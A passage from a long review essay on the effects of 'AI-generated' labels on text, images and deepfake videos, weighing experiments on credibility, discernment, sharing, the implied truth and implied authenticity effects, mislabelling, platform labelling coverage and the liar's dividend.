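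Li and Yang recruited the whole labelled group before the unlabelled one, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Lin and Zhang's participants could see labelled and unlabelled posts in the same session, which invites comparison and could explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Altay and Gilardi describe a 2022 experiment by Longoni and colleagues in which AI labels lowered perceived accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when people saw only one kind of label, and by 3.6 points when they saw both AI and human labels. Seeing both kinds can enlarge a label's effect, but it doesn't obviously explain why false posts would gain credibility.

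Until someone replicates the crossover with more posts and a plainer label, it is better read as a warning that labels can go wrong in unexpected ways than as an estimate of their usual effect.

### The machine-heuristic explanation

Lin and Zhang attribute the rise to the machine heuristic. In their account, the label first makes readers less critical, which helps false posts. Motivated readers then consider how well a post explains things. Because these readers stereotype AI as competent but cold, they mark down the true posts, where good explanation matters more. Lin and Zhang add that optimism about technology in China may strengthen the first step.

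If the machine heuristic were the only process at work, true posts would gain credibility too, so the explanation needs a second process that counteracts the first, mainly for true posts. Lin and Zhang measured neither process and proposed both after their predictions had failed. It is unclear why readers would treat a rumour about cancer and food as objective data but a correction of such a rumour as a matter of explanation, when the same AI model wrote both in the same chatty style. Chinese attitudes to technology cannot fully explain the result either, given what Li and Yang found.

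The topics studied are another difficulty. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*, which reports two surveys in Germany, notes that research on automated news has mainly used subjects full of numbers, such as weather forecasts, earthquakes and financial reports. Some of those studies found AI-written texts more credible than human ones, others found them less credible or saw no difference, and a meta-analysis found that any differences were small. A machine's reputation for accuracy plausibly adds most to the credibility of texts full of numbers, and it is less clear that it would help a chatty post about eye disease.

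Lin and Zhang measured negative attitudes to AI. Among participants with more negative attitudes, the label lowered ratings of true posts more and, on the food topic, raised ratings of false posts less. We would expect this if people's opinion of AI affects how they respond to the label. But even among the more negative participants (one standard deviation above the average), the label raised the credibility of false food posts by 0.69 points. These participants were not really hostile to AI, as their average score was 3.2 on a scale whose midpoint is 3. Participants answered the attitude questions after rating the posts, so the labels could have influenced their answers.

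### How the results fit the cue account

Only three of the studies included both true and false text. Researchers need both to tell whether a label lowers readers' trust regardless of accuracy or prompts them to read more closely.

| Study | Effect on true text | Effect on false text | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | Falls | Falls about as much | Blanket doubt |
| Li and Yang | No clear change | No clear change | None for accuracy, slight redistribution for sharing |
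| Lin and Zhang | Falls | Rises | Redistribution towards false posts |
| Wang and colleagues | Truth did not vary; belief falls | Not tested | Doubt, but no test of discernment |
| Toff and Simon | Truth did not vary; trust in the outlet falls | Not tested | Doubt about the outlet, but no test of discernment |

None of the five studies shows that labels help readers separate true from false. The idea that readers treat the label as a negative cue fits Altay and Gilardi's results best, and their experiment with definitions shows that readers take the label to mean roughly "nobody checked this". Toff and Simon's results fit too, since a cue affects only people who have a rule for interpreting it. Readers who know how journalists work have more reason to think that something is missing when no journalist is involved.

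No simple version of the account predicts Lin and Zhang's crossover. The version that comes closest is that readers judged labelled posts by the label rather than the content, which would explain why they judged true and false posts alike.

The theory also predicts that people who care about a topic rely less on cues. Lin and Zhang asked participants how important and valuable they found each topic and how much they already knew about it. Higher involvement made no significant difference to the label's effect on true posts. It made the rise larger for false posts about heart and eye health, contrary to the prediction, but seemed to make it smaller for false food posts. The paper's table gives a test statistic of −0.19 for the food result, but the coefficient and standard error beside it imply −1.90, which is just short of significance.

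This is a weak test of the theory. Chaiken's experiments changed how much participants had at stake, whereas Lin and Zhang only measured how interested people said they were, and their participants had nothing at stake when they rated posts for the survey. The mixed result neither supports nor rules out the idea that readers who care about a subject will not be swayed by the label.

In the American and British experiments, labels made readers more doubtful by about 4% of the rating scale. In the earlier feed of 1,000 posts, a label should lower a reader's estimate that a post is true from 72% to 40%, so a 4% drop would be in the right direction but much too small. If AI-written text is as accurate as other text, a label should not lower the estimate at all.

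## AI labels on images and video

An AI label should matter more on a video of a dam bursting than on a written report, because the video offers a kind of evidence that the report doesn't. Suppose a viewer thinks the story has a 40% chance of being true, based only on the caption and the account that posted it. If real disaster stories are nine times as likely as invented ones to come with footage like this, watching the video should raise the estimate to 86%. If the viewer then learns from a label that AI made the footage, the estimate should fall back to about 40%. It should fall further only if false claims are more likely than true ones to come with AI videos.

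A caption can be true or false whether or not its image is AI-generated. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study with six posts of each kind, used an AI image of rubbish in the streets of Paris to illustrate a real strike by refuse collectors. It also used a genuine photograph of a 2014 fire with a false claim that Sean Combs's mansion had burned down.

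### How well people spot AI images unaided

How well people recognise AI images without a label depends heavily on the picture.

People were surprisingly good at telling AI portraits from real photographs in a 2025 experiment. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes the online study, begun in August 2025, in which participants judged one face at a time as real or AI. The AI faces came from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. According to a reanalysis in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), participants recognised 84.7% of the AI portraits and 85.7% of the real photographs. About two thirds said they looked for a painting-like quality, which may not remain a useful clue.

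In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to sort sets of 20 images into real and AI-generated. Their average accuracy was 54%, barely better than guessing. But he deliberately chose difficult images from the generator Midjourney, so his result is a poor estimate of how well people identify AI images in general. It may be a better estimate for deliberate fakes, because someone who wants to deceive people can also make many images and post the most convincing one.

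*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) reports that people told real images from AI images with 69% accuracy for everyday scenes and 60% for a category of special scenes. They recognised about 80% of the real images in both categories, but only 58% of the AI images in everyday scenes and 40% in special ones. Participants leaned towards calling images real, which is the error that an AI label could correct.

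All of these people knew that they were looking for AI. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) came closer to ordinary reading by mentioning AI only after participants had seen the article. It showed 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California, illustrated with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched AI image. When the image had no credit or label, 47.2% of those who had seen the real photograph said it was AI-generated, compared with 45.8% of those who had seen the AI image. Their answers were almost unrelated to which image they had seen, though many were probably guessing because they had to answer yes or no from memory.

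Training can help people recognise AI images. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts working for the US government in 2024 became better at telling real images from AI ones after an expert spent 30 minutes pointing out patterns in 57 examples. In the *Bridging the Gap* tests, seeing a few examples raised recognition of AI images from 42% to 56%. Labels might also teach people this way, since every correctly labelled image shows what AI output looks like, but that would need its own test. For now, the premise that people need help is sound for well-chosen fakes and for anyone who isn't actively looking for fakes, but weaker for ordinary portraits.

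### Warning people that a video may be fake

*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a warning makes people look more closely. About 1,100 people in the UK watched five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. For some participants, one of the five was a high-quality deepfake by a visual effects artist.

In one experiment, people who saw a deepfake without a warning were no more likely to report something out of the ordinary (32.9%) than people who saw only genuine videos (34.1%). A third group learned beforehand what deepfakes are and that at least one of the five videos was fake. In this group, 21.6% picked only the deepfake, and everyone else wrongly picked at least one genuine video.

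The 21.6% figure may understate how well people judged each video, because it counts only those who got all five right. Someone who judged each video correctly 74% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all five right about 22% of the time. The experiment can't show how much the warning helped, since only the warned group had to say which videos were fake. It does show that most people failed to find the fake even after being told to look for one.

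Lewis and colleagues also offer a simple model of what a warning can do. Let F be the share of fake videos that a viewer recognises as fake, R the share of genuine videos that the viewer recognises as genuine, and π the share of all videos that are fake. When the viewer decides that a video is fake, the chance of being right is

P(fake | judged fake) = Fπ / [Fπ + (1 − R)(1 − π)]

A viewer who is as good with videos as the participants above were with portraits would recognize 85% of fake videos (F) and 86% of real ones (R). If a fifth of the videos are fake, 60% of those the viewer calls fake will be fake. If a general warning made the viewer more suspicious, raising F to 90% and lowering R to 75%, the viewer would catch more fakes, but only 47% of the videos they called fake would be fake. Lewis and colleagues cite an experiment by Ternovski and colleagues in which a general warning about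 deepfakes made people disbelieve both real and fake videos.

A label on a specific clip avoids part of this problem, because viewers don't have to find the fake themselves. But they have to trust whoever applied the label, since most of them can't check it by eye. The warned group's performance is also a reason to doubt that labels work by making viewers inspect the footage more closely.

### Labels on misleading images

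In the largest test of labels on individual images, Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in October and December 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as both AI-generated and misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and others saw it with a label in a small banner below the image.

The researchers distinguish two purposes for such a banner. Process labels tell people how an image was made, for example that it was generated with AI or digitally altered. Harm labels warn that the image could mislead people. Hybrid labels do both. The table shows, in standard deviations (SD), how much several of the labels lowered belief in the post's main claim.

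| Label | Experiment | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | First | −0.14 |
| "False", citing review by fact-checkers | First | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | First | −0.27 |
| Misleading and digitally altered | Second | −0.28 |
| Misleading and AI-generated | Second | −0.34 |

A drop of 0.14 SD is small: it would move a person in the middle of the unlabelled group down to about the 44th percentile. The strongest hybrid label would move the same person to about the 37th. Combining the two messages had a larger effect than either alone, but a smaller one than the sum of their separate effects, probably because many people who saw only one message inferred the other.

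Participants' ratings support this explanation. In the second experiment, they rated the plain AI label 0.21 SD more helpful for judging whether the content was true than the label warning that the image could mislead people. They evidently treated information about the image's origin as information about whether the content was true, which was correct for these posts.

For images, the "False" label's effect was not reliably larger than the AI label's. In Altay and Gilardi's study of headlines, a "false" label lowered ratings about three times as much as an AI label. The smaller gap for images fits the idea that the origin of content matters more when the content is supposed to be evidence, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

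Plain AI labels barely changed how willing people said they were to share, like or comment. Willingness to share fell by 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations in the two experiments. The changes in liking and commenting were no larger, and none of the changes differed reliably from zero. The other three labels in the first experiment, which did not mention AI, reduced intended sharing and liking.

Forgetting the label doesn't explain the sharing result, since people answered the questions about sharing immediately after seeing the post. The label still affected their belief when they rated it later, after an unrelated task. People can evidently doubt an image and still be willing to share it, and a platform that only wants to inform viewers might welcome that.

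The AI label also did not make people more interested in finding out more about the post (the estimates were −0.03 and −0.02 SD). Interest should have increased if the label had prompted people to check the claim, but they only believed the claim a little less.

Labels may well have different effects on a real platform. Participants saw a single post, and some said they had not noticed the label at first. People are even more likely to miss a label in a busy feed. The experiments also took place when many Americans knew little about generative AI. The largest limitation is that every image was misleading, so the experiments did not test how labels affect people's responses to true claims.

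### Labels on true and false claims

In April 2025, Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed the same 24 posts to 1,354 people, half from the US and half from the EU. Participants answered a yes-or-no question about the claim in each post, such as whether Hurricane Milton had flooded Disneyland. Twelve claims were true and twelve were false. In each group, six claims came with AI images and six with human-made ones.

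The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The control group saw no labels. The labelling group saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI image. In the mislabelling group, a third of the AI images had no label and a third of the genuine photographs had one.

The researchers made three predictions about the effect of labels. Labels might make people think harder about every post, or only about the labelled ones, and in either case judgements should become more accurate. Alternatively, people might assume that labelled claims were false and unlabelled claims were true.

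The results mostly support the last prediction. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But participants who saw labels were less accurate than the control group on true claims with AI images and on false claims with human-made images. Accuracy on true claims with human-made images hardly changed.

The table estimates the size of these changes by converting the study's regression coefficients into the share of correct answers for a typical participant and post. Rounding could shift each figure by a percentage point or two, and the figures differ slightly from the averages above.

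| Claim and image | No labels | Correct labels | A third mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | 84% | 88% | 84% |
| True claim, AI image | 45% | 37% | 42% |
| False claim, human-made image | 72% | 68% | 69% |
| True claim, human-made image | 35% | 37% | 35% |

Correct labels helped people reject false AI posts, but they reduced accuracy on true AI posts by about twice as much as they improved it on false ones. The third row shows a separate problem, which concerns posts without a label. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) also found that labels had a small spillover effect on unlabelled images, about a fifth as large as the direct effect of a label.

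The drop in d′ mentioned earlier, from 0.47 in the control group to 0.41 in the two groups that saw labels, is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046) and tiny compared with the differences between individuals. This is too little evidence to conclude that labels make people worse at telling true from false, but there is no sign of the improvement that closer thinking should have brought.

Labels did not make participants more suspicious overall either. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, people who saw labels became more cautious about AI images and less cautious about human-made ones, and the two shifts roughly cancelled out. The viewer in the earlier example made the same adjustment, but it could not help participants here because the label was unrelated to truth.

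Participants were also suspicious to begin with. The researchers had told them to identify posts containing false claims, and the table suggests that they believed fewer than half of the true posts. Because they already rejected so many false posts, extra doubt could correct few remaining errors. People browsing for fun may start out more trusting.

### Was it a mistake to rely on the label?

Höltervennhoff and colleagues call the pattern overreliance, which fairly describes the result but doesn't show that each participant reasoned badly. Someone who sees what looks like a photograph of a single house left standing after the Los Angeles wildfires has some evidence that the house survived. A label revealing that AI made the image removes that evidence, so it is sensible to believe the claim less, even though the claim is true.

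Readers make a mistake if an "AI-generated" label leads them to believe a claim less than they would if the post had no image. Testing for this requires a group that sees only the captions, which neither Höltervennhoff and colleagues nor Wittenberg and colleagues included. Without that group, we can't tell how much of the drop in belief in true claims was a reasonable response to losing the image as evidence, and how much came from people taking "AI-generated" to mean "false".

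Participants also never learned which claims were true, so they could not discover that the labels did not help separate true posts from false ones in this set. They had to rely on what they had learned elsewhere. If most AI images they had seen with news claims were fakes, their doubt was reasonable, though misplaced in this experiment.

Participants were poor at judging whether the labels were correct. In the group with only correct labels, 67.3% said they had noticed AI images without a label, and 48.9% thought that some human-made images had been labelled by mistake. In the group where a third of the posts really were mislabelled, the figures were only slightly higher, at 72% and 52.8%. The questions were leading, which may have inflated all four figures. But if people could recognise mislabelled posts, the gap between the groups should have been much larger.

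Even so, participants kept using labels when some were wrong. As the table shows, the benefit for false AI posts almost disappeared in the mislabelling group, probably because people believed the AI images that were missing their label. A platform that labels two thirds of its AI images could therefore get much less than two thirds of the benefit, although the estimates are too rough to show how much less.

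### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Two studies, one by Wittenberg and colleagues and one by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, found that labels lower belief in false claims with AI images, the only kind of post that both tested. Their results can seem to conflict because the first study found that labels reduce belief in misleading images, while the second found no gain in discernment.

The studies disagree because they differ in how often the labelled claims were false. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, every labelled claim was misleading, so a participant who doubted anything with a label was always right. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, half of the labelled claims and half of the unlabelled ones were false, so the label couldn't help on average, however people used it. The first design would make blanket doubt of labelled claims look like good judgement,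 while under the second, relying on the label wouldn't register as good judgement even if it might be a valid clue elsewhere.

In the table, correct labels raised accuracy by about 4 points on false AI posts and lowered it by about 8 on true ones. At those rates, labels would improve judgements of AI posts overall only if more than about two thirds of them were false. That share would probably be lower for a less suspicious audience. This rough estimate leaves out unlabelled posts and treats all mistakes as equally bad, although a mistake about a flood warning, for example, could do more harm than most.

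We can't tell from either design which side of that line a real platform is on. Wittenberg and colleagues note that much AI content is meant as entertainment and has little capacity to deceive, so a set of entirely misleading posts is certainly the wrong model for a whole feed. An even split is just as arbitrary. A more informative experiment would give one group a feed where most labelled claims are false and another group a feed where most are true, and let people find out whether their judgements were right. People would be calibrating if their trust in labelled posts settled at different levels in the two feeds, and reacting to the word "AI" if it fell by the same amount in both.

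### Believed origin and actual origin

Labels might also affect trust in whoever publishes the image. After reading the article about California, participants in Adena and colleagues' experiment could ask for the outlet's weekly newsletter. About 36.5% of those who saw the real photograph without a credit asked for it, compared with between 37% and 39.3% of those who saw the other versions, including the labeled AI image. On average, neither the AI image nor its label made a detectable difference.

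People's beliefs about the image were a much better predictor. Those who thought it was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when they had seen the real photograph. They also thought less of the outlet. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive behaviour, but they did not assign beliefs at random, and they asked about the image only after people had decided on the newsletter. Readers who already distrusted the outlet may have been more likely both to decline its newsletter and to suspect that its photograph was AI-generated.

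The lack of an average effect doesn't rule out their explanation either. Suppose believing an image is AI-generated cuts sign-ups by 10 percentage points, and a label convinces an extra fifth of readers that the image is AI-generated. The label would then cut sign-ups by only 2 points, too little to detect with roughly 700 people per version.

A label may also change how people see the image itself. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Eiserbeck and colleagues that used only real photographs. When people believed a smiling face was AI-generated, much of the brain's usual early emotional response to the smile disappeared. Responses to angry faces did not change. A label that acted this early would bias how people process content, and viewers could hardly correct for the bias because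 they wouldn't notice it.

Mitrevska and colleagues looked for such effects by recording the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people. Participants saw AI and real faces labelled "Made with AI", labelled "Made by a human" or without a label, and some of the labels were wrong. Brain responses were much the same for AI and real faces. They seemed stronger when a face had a label, and a later response, which the researchers link to re-evaluation, seemed stronger when the label was wrong. But the plausible range for each of these label effects includes zero, so the results are weak evidence at best.

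The researchers had selected AI faces that an earlier group of participants reliably rated as looking artificial, so it is odd that the paper presents the faces as impossible to tell apart. If a face already looks AI-generated, a matching label adds little, and a contradictory label may be surprising just because it conflicts with the face's appearance.

People glanced at labelled faces more often than at unlabelled ones, but each glance was shorter and total viewing time did not increase. The label was in the bottom corner of the image, far enough from the centre that people had to move their eyes to read it. The extra glances may therefore come from people looking back and forth between the face and the label, rather than examining the face more closely.

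## What people infer when a label is missing

Someone who has just scrolled past several clips labelled "AI" may assume that an unlabelled clip of a dam is real footage. That assumption is correct if the platform labels every AI clip, but if it misses many of them, the dam clip may be AI-generated too.

Researchers first studied this kind of inference with fact-checkers' warnings. In the implied truth effect, posts without a warning seem more credible because other posts have one. The equivalent for AI labels is the implied authenticity effect, in which unlabelled images and videos seem more likely to be genuine because others are labelled.

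### When a missing label is evidence

In the earlier feed of 1,000 posts, 200 are AI-made. Of those, 60% are false, compared with 20% of the human-made posts. What a viewer should conclude from a missing label depends on how many of the AI-made posts are labeled.

| Share of AI posts labelled | Chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made | Chance that an unlabelled post is false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 28% |
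| A third | 14% | 26% |
| 61% | 9% | 24% |
| All | 0% | 20% |

If the platform labels a third of the AI posts, 240 of the 933 unlabelled posts are false. A missing label should then lower a viewer's estimate of the chance that a post is false from 28% to only about 26%. A viewer who assumes that all AI posts are labelled will lower it to 20%, which is too low. The error is much larger for the AI posts that the platform missed, because 60% of those are false.

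The table assumes that the platform is equally likely to label true and false AI posts. But honest creators tick the disclosure box and leave provenance data in place, while people who want to deceive have reasons to do neither. Suppose the platform labels 67 AI posts, of which 47 are true and 20 are false. The chance that an unlabelled post is false is then 28%, the same as it would be without labels, and the chance for a labelled post is 30%. A third of the AI posts still carry a correct label, but viewers can learn little about whether a post is true from either the label or its absence.

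### How much AI content goes unlabelled

The best recent evidence on how often platforms label deepfakes comes from Rijsbosch and colleagues, who searched four platforms in August 2026 for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump". Among 400 posts sampled from these and similar searches, they identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) carried a platform's AI label. With so few deepfakes, the true share labelled in such searches could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 47%. The deepfakes in the full sample, which also included posts found by searching for AI-related words, had a median of 160,000 views.

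The auditors counted only posts with clear visual signs of AI or other manipulation. They may therefore have missed the most convincing deepfakes, and nobody knows how often platforms label those.

Coverage was better in the upload test described earlier, where platforms labelled 61% of the posts. Instagram labelled 14 of 17 uploads, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. But nearly all of these files still had their provenance signals, and the researchers had not tried to hide anything. Someone spreading a fake flood video could strip the signals first, so platforms would probably label less than 61% of deliberately deceptive posts.

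Most earlier audits summarised by Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on half or fewer of the AI posts they examined, although they sampled posts in different ways. In June 2025, for example, the organisation AI Forensics found labels or AI hashtags on about half of the AI content in popular TikTok searches and less than a quarter of it on Instagram.

A missing label may also mean only that the platform has not labelled the post yet. The 2026 audit found labels on posts from years when platforms labelled much less, and the platforms may have added some of those labels later. Viewers who see a clip in its first hours may see no label, even if later viewers do.

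### Fact-checks and the implied truth effect

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, explain the inference with a simple model. A reader starts with some belief that a headline is true (t). The reader also has a rough idea of how likely fact-checkers are to have checked it (c) and how likely they are to make a mistake if they do (e). From these it follows that, when there is no warning,

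P(true | no warning) = t(1 − ce) / [t(1 − ce) + (1 − t)(1 − c(1 − e))]

The absence of a warning raises the probability that a headline is true whenever there is some chance that fact-checkers checked it and they are right more often than wrong. A perfectly rational reader should therefore trust a headline a little more when it has no warning, and how much more depends on how many headlines the reader thinks fact-checkers check.

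With AI labels, readers need two steps to infer that an unlabeled post is more likely to be true. The missing label makes the post less likely to be AI-made, but that makes it more likely to be true only if AI posts are false more often than other posts, as they are in the example feed.

In the first of two experiments, 5,271 Americans rated 12 true and 12 false headlines in the summer of 2017. Some of them saw the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", a notice Facebook used at the time, on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the perceived accuracy of those headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. In the same group, perceived accuracy rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These increases were about a third as large as the drop for headlines with the warning.

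In the second experiment, in 2019, 1,568 people who were willing to share political content online said which headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw no stamps, another saw a red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines, and a third also saw a "TRUE" stamp on three quarters of the true ones.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
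| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

The "FALSE" stamps made people more willing to share false headlines that had no stamp. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed this effect and slightly reversed it. With both stamps in use, readers could tell that a headline without a stamp had not been checked. The "TRUE" stamps also made people less willing to share unchecked true headlines, so a small news outlet whose stories fact-checkers never reach could lose readers.

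The spillover in the second column was a reasonable inference. Of the 20 unstamped headlines in that group, 16 were true, and fact-checkers had checked 12 of those. Only half of all the headlines were true, so readers had good reason to trust the unstamped ones more. The inference misled them about the four false headlines that were left unstamped. Still, willingness to share false headlines, stamped and unstamped combined, fell from 29.8% to about 21%.

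Pennycook and colleagues calculate that warnings will increase average belief in false news and its spread if fact-checkers flag fewer than a third of false headlines. Their results on sharing fit that threshold, but their results on belief suggest one nearer a quarter. Both calculations assume that the spillover onto unlabelled headlines stays the same size when warnings are rare. The researchers acknowledge that it may shrink if people realise that most headlines go unchecked.

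### Do AI labels have the same effect?

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this with 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each saw 12 Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics, and rated whether the event in the image had really happened. Six used genuine news photographs, and six used AI-made or altered images that fact-checkers had identified, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. A control group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images had a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

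The "AI-generated" label lowered belief that the event had happened by 0.27 standard deviations, or about 9 points on a 100-point scale. The "Misleading" label had almost the same effect, which is unsurprising because the text beneath it also said that the post contained AI-generated media. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations, or 1.9 points.

The rise was 2.4 points for genuine photographs and 1.1 points for unlabelled AI images. The 1.1-point rise could easily be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two figures. The researchers say the study was too small to determine which kind of image gains more.

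The distinction matters because believing more in a genuine photograph of a real event is not an error. Only the increase in belief for unlabelled AI images made participants' judgements worse, and the evidence for that increase is the weakest. If the estimates are accurate, the labels improved judgement of nine posts (three labelled fakes and six real photographs) and slightly worsened it for the three unlabelled AI images. But the mix of posts favoured the labels. The AI images showed events that had not happened as depicted, and the study included no genuine photographs with false captions, which might also have gained credibility.

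Höltervennhoff and colleagues did include such posts. They found that labels on AI images made people somewhat worse at rejecting false claims with human-made images, as the earlier table shows. So labels on other images may make people more likely to believe a post that presents an old flood photograph as this morning's news, even if the platform labels every AI image correctly.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar spillover from two much larger survey experiments, in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. When only some of the AI images had labels, people thought the unlabelled content was more authentic. The labels also made people less likely to believe the posts that carried them and less willing to share them, even when the claims were true. The reported spillover is about authenticity, so it doesn't show that people also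 became more willing to believe the claims in unlabelled posts.

Two other studies found little or no spillover. *It Works When It Works* tested whether seeing labelled AI images made people more likely to think that later, unlabelled AI images were made by a person. The total effect was close to zero. The researchers attribute this to two opposing effects: seeing labels made people more inclined to take unlabelled images as authentic, but also more sceptical in general. This is plausible, but comparing people who saw labels with people who didn't can directly measure only the sum of the two effects, so separating them requires further assumptions.

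Altay and Gilardi found no significant spillover in either of their headline experiments. In the second, they told participants that any AI-generated headlines would be labelled, so participants had good reason to infer that the rest were human-made. The results look less contradictory when put on a common scale.

| Study | Notice | Effect on labelled items (points out of 100) | Effect on unlabelled items |
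|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, first experiment | "Disputed" on headlines | −3.2 | +1.1 |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | AI labels on images | −9 | +1.9 |
| Altay and Gilardi, second experiment | AI label on headlines | −2 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The plausible range for the last figure is −0.8 to +2.2 points, which includes both of the other spillovers. The headline experiment therefore shows that any spillover is small, but doesn't rule it out.

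People may also learn less from a missing label on a headline than on an image. Altay and Gilardi suggest that readers assume headlines are human-made unless told otherwise. If so, a missing label only confirms what they already thought. People are more suspicious of images. In the British experiment by Adena and colleagues, nearly half of the people who saw a real, unlabeled news photograph said AI had made it. If people become more suspicious of everything they see, a missing label would reassure them more, and the spillover could grow.

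Even a small spillover can matter because it applies to so many posts. If a third of the AI posts in the feed of 1,000 had labels, 40 false posts would be labeled and 240 would not. With the effects that Pawelczyk and colleagues found, the total rise in belief across the 240 unlabeled posts would slightly exceed the total fall across the 40 labeled ones, so average belief in false posts would rise by 0.3 points out of 100. Average belief in true posts would rise by 1.5 points, so people would become more trusting overall and also slightly better at telling true posts from false ones.

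This illustration is rough because a quarter of the posts in the experiment had labels, compared with one in 15 here, and rarer labels probably reassure people less about unlabeled posts. If the spillover were below 1.5 points, belief in false posts would fall instead.

### Human work with an AI label

Platforms can also label too many posts. Even a fairly accurate detector will produce more wrong labels as the amount of human-made content grows. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the AI posts in the feed of 1,000 and wrongly flags 5% of the human-made ones. It will label 160 of the 200 AI posts and 40 of the 800 human-made ones, so a fifth of its labels will be wrong. About 52% of the labelled posts will be false, compared with 60% if every label were correct.

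Altay and Gilardi's experiment with mislabelled headlines showed that a wrong label damages credibility about as much as a correct one. The researchers link this to the tainted truth effect, in which a mistaken warning reduces belief in accurate information. Viewers can rarely correct for this because they are poor at telling which labels are wrong. A photographer whose picture of a real flood gets an AI label can complain to the platform, but most people who saw the picture will never learn of the mistake.

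It is sometimes unclear which label an image should have. Pawelczyk and colleagues' images included a photograph of the activist Greta Thunberg in which someone had replaced the words on her sign. The researchers note that this could be ordinary photo editing, in which case "Misleading" might be a better label than "AI-generated".

How much a wrong label lowers trust may depend on the content shown alongside it. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which participants read human-written profiles of Airbnb hosts, some of which the researchers attributed to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. In a mixture, readers can compare a host who apparently used AI to write a profile with one who apparently took the trouble to write it, whereas if all the profiles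 seem to come from AI, the attribution gives readers no reason to prefer one host to another.

Social media feeds mix AI-generated and human-made content, so this evidence suggests that AI labels would reduce trust most there. The effect might shrink if AI content became so common that people expected it everywhere. But Jakesch and colleagues studied trust in profiles, and people may react differently to news clips.

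### Dismissing real evidence as fake

The liar's dividend is the advantage dishonest people gain when the public knows that convincing fakes exist, because they can dismiss real evidence as fake. For example, if a real video shows water pouring through a dam that its owner had called safe, the owner can claim that AI made the video.

AI labels could make this denial less believable. If viewers know that the platform labels all AI videos, the missing label is evidence against the owner's claim. The extra belief in genuine photographs that Pawelczyk and colleagues observed would also weaken the denial. But when a platform labels only a third of its AI content, the owner can reply that it missed this video. In the feed of 1,000 posts, the missing label would lower the chance that the video is AI-made only from 20% to 14%, which is too small a drop to refute the denial.

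Labels could also make such denials more believable, either by reminding people how much fake content there is or by wrongly marking the genuine video as AI-generated. A wrong label on the dam video would especially help the owner, who could cite the platform as an apparently neutral source.

The evidence on general distrust is mixed. *It Works When It Works* reports that earlier labels made people more sceptical, and general warnings about deepfakes can make people doubt real videos. But when Altay and Gilardi measured participants' trust in news and journalists before and after they rated the headlines, AI labels made no detectable difference. None of these labelling experiments included a public denial of a genuine video, so they don't show whether labels make such a denial more or less convincing.

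### Does it help to say that labels are fallible?

Some people assume that unlabelled content has been verified even when they are told that labelling is incomplete. In their second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues told participants that Snopes, a fact-checking site, had checked 75% of the headlines. They also told those who saw only "FALSE" stamps that a headline without one was either unchecked or had turned out to be true. Afterwards, 38.3% of this group still said that the unstamped headlines had been checked and verified, compared with 16% of those who also saw "TRUE" stamps.

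Mitrevska and colleagues cite this as evidence that the implied truth effect survives an explanation of the labelling policy. It does, but the explanation gave people a good reason to trust unstamped headlines more, because a high share of headlines, 75%, had been checked. Every participant who saw stamps also got an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect would have been larger without one. A better test for AI labels would be to tell one group that the platform labels 30% of AI images and another that it labels 90%, then compare how much each group trusts unlabelled images.

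A vague message such as "labels may be wrong" is less promising, because the two kinds of mistake require opposite adjustments. Viewers should be less reassured by a missing label if platforms miss many AI posts, and less suspicious of a labeled post if platforms wrongly label many human posts. People who hear only that labels are unreliable don't know which way to adjust, and may doubt everything a little more.

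Specific figures on coverage would be more useful, but they are hard to get. Platforms must report their moderation decisions to a public EU database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter the four platforms' entries for labelling decisions. Even with a complete count of labels, calculating coverage would require an estimate of how much AI content the platform failed to label.

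## Believing a label and being influenced anyway

A viewer can notice an AI label, believe it and still be influenced by the content. The fifth premise in the case for labels assumes otherwise, because it says that a change in judgement changes how much the content influences people and what they do. To test it, researchers have to separate four things that a label on the clip of the burst dam might change:

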